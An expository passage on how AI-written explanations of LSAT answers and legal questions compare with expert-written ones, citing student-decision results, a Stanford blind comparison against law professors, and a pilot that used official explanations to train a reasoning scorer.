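In 2020, Bansal and colleagues found no automated method that could generate reasonable explanations of LSAT answers. ChatGPT-5 can now write them from a prompt of a few sentences, without examples. Students made better decisions with its explanations than with the expert-written ones, and rated them higher for understanding (4.40 against 3.85 out of 5) and clarity (4.40 against 3.70).

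The study measured only what students did and how they rated the explanations, so the results do not show that ChatGPT-5's explanations describe how it chose its answers.

The result is also evidence against treating the 2021 expert texts as an upper bound on how much explanations can help people make decisions, since one kind of generated explanation did better by 17 points. But the experts were not free to compare the options when they wrote those texts, and a tutor who could compare them might have helped students more than ChatGPT-5 did.

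Law professors do not always write the better text, even when they have more freedom. In a Stanford study, 16 professors answered 40 contract-law questions and then compared answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, according to *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026). They also flagged AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than colleagues' answers, according to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*. These results make it harder to assume that a text is the best available because an expert wrote it. However, the professors judged answers to legal questions, not explanations of an AI's predictions, and their preferences do not show that a text improves anyone's decisions.

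Expert explanations can also help improve a model's reasoning. Ku used official LSAT explanations to train a model that scores reasoning, then had it choose among five attempts by a small language model. This raised the small model's accuracy on the April 2025 test from 51.9% to 63.6%, compared with 55.8% when using the most common of the five answers. This was a pilot with 209 training examples and one small model. On the nine questions where the scoring model succeeded and the majority vote failed, the scoring model picked attempts that examined each option more carefully, much as the official explanations do. ChatGPT-5 had also been prompted to comment on every option.
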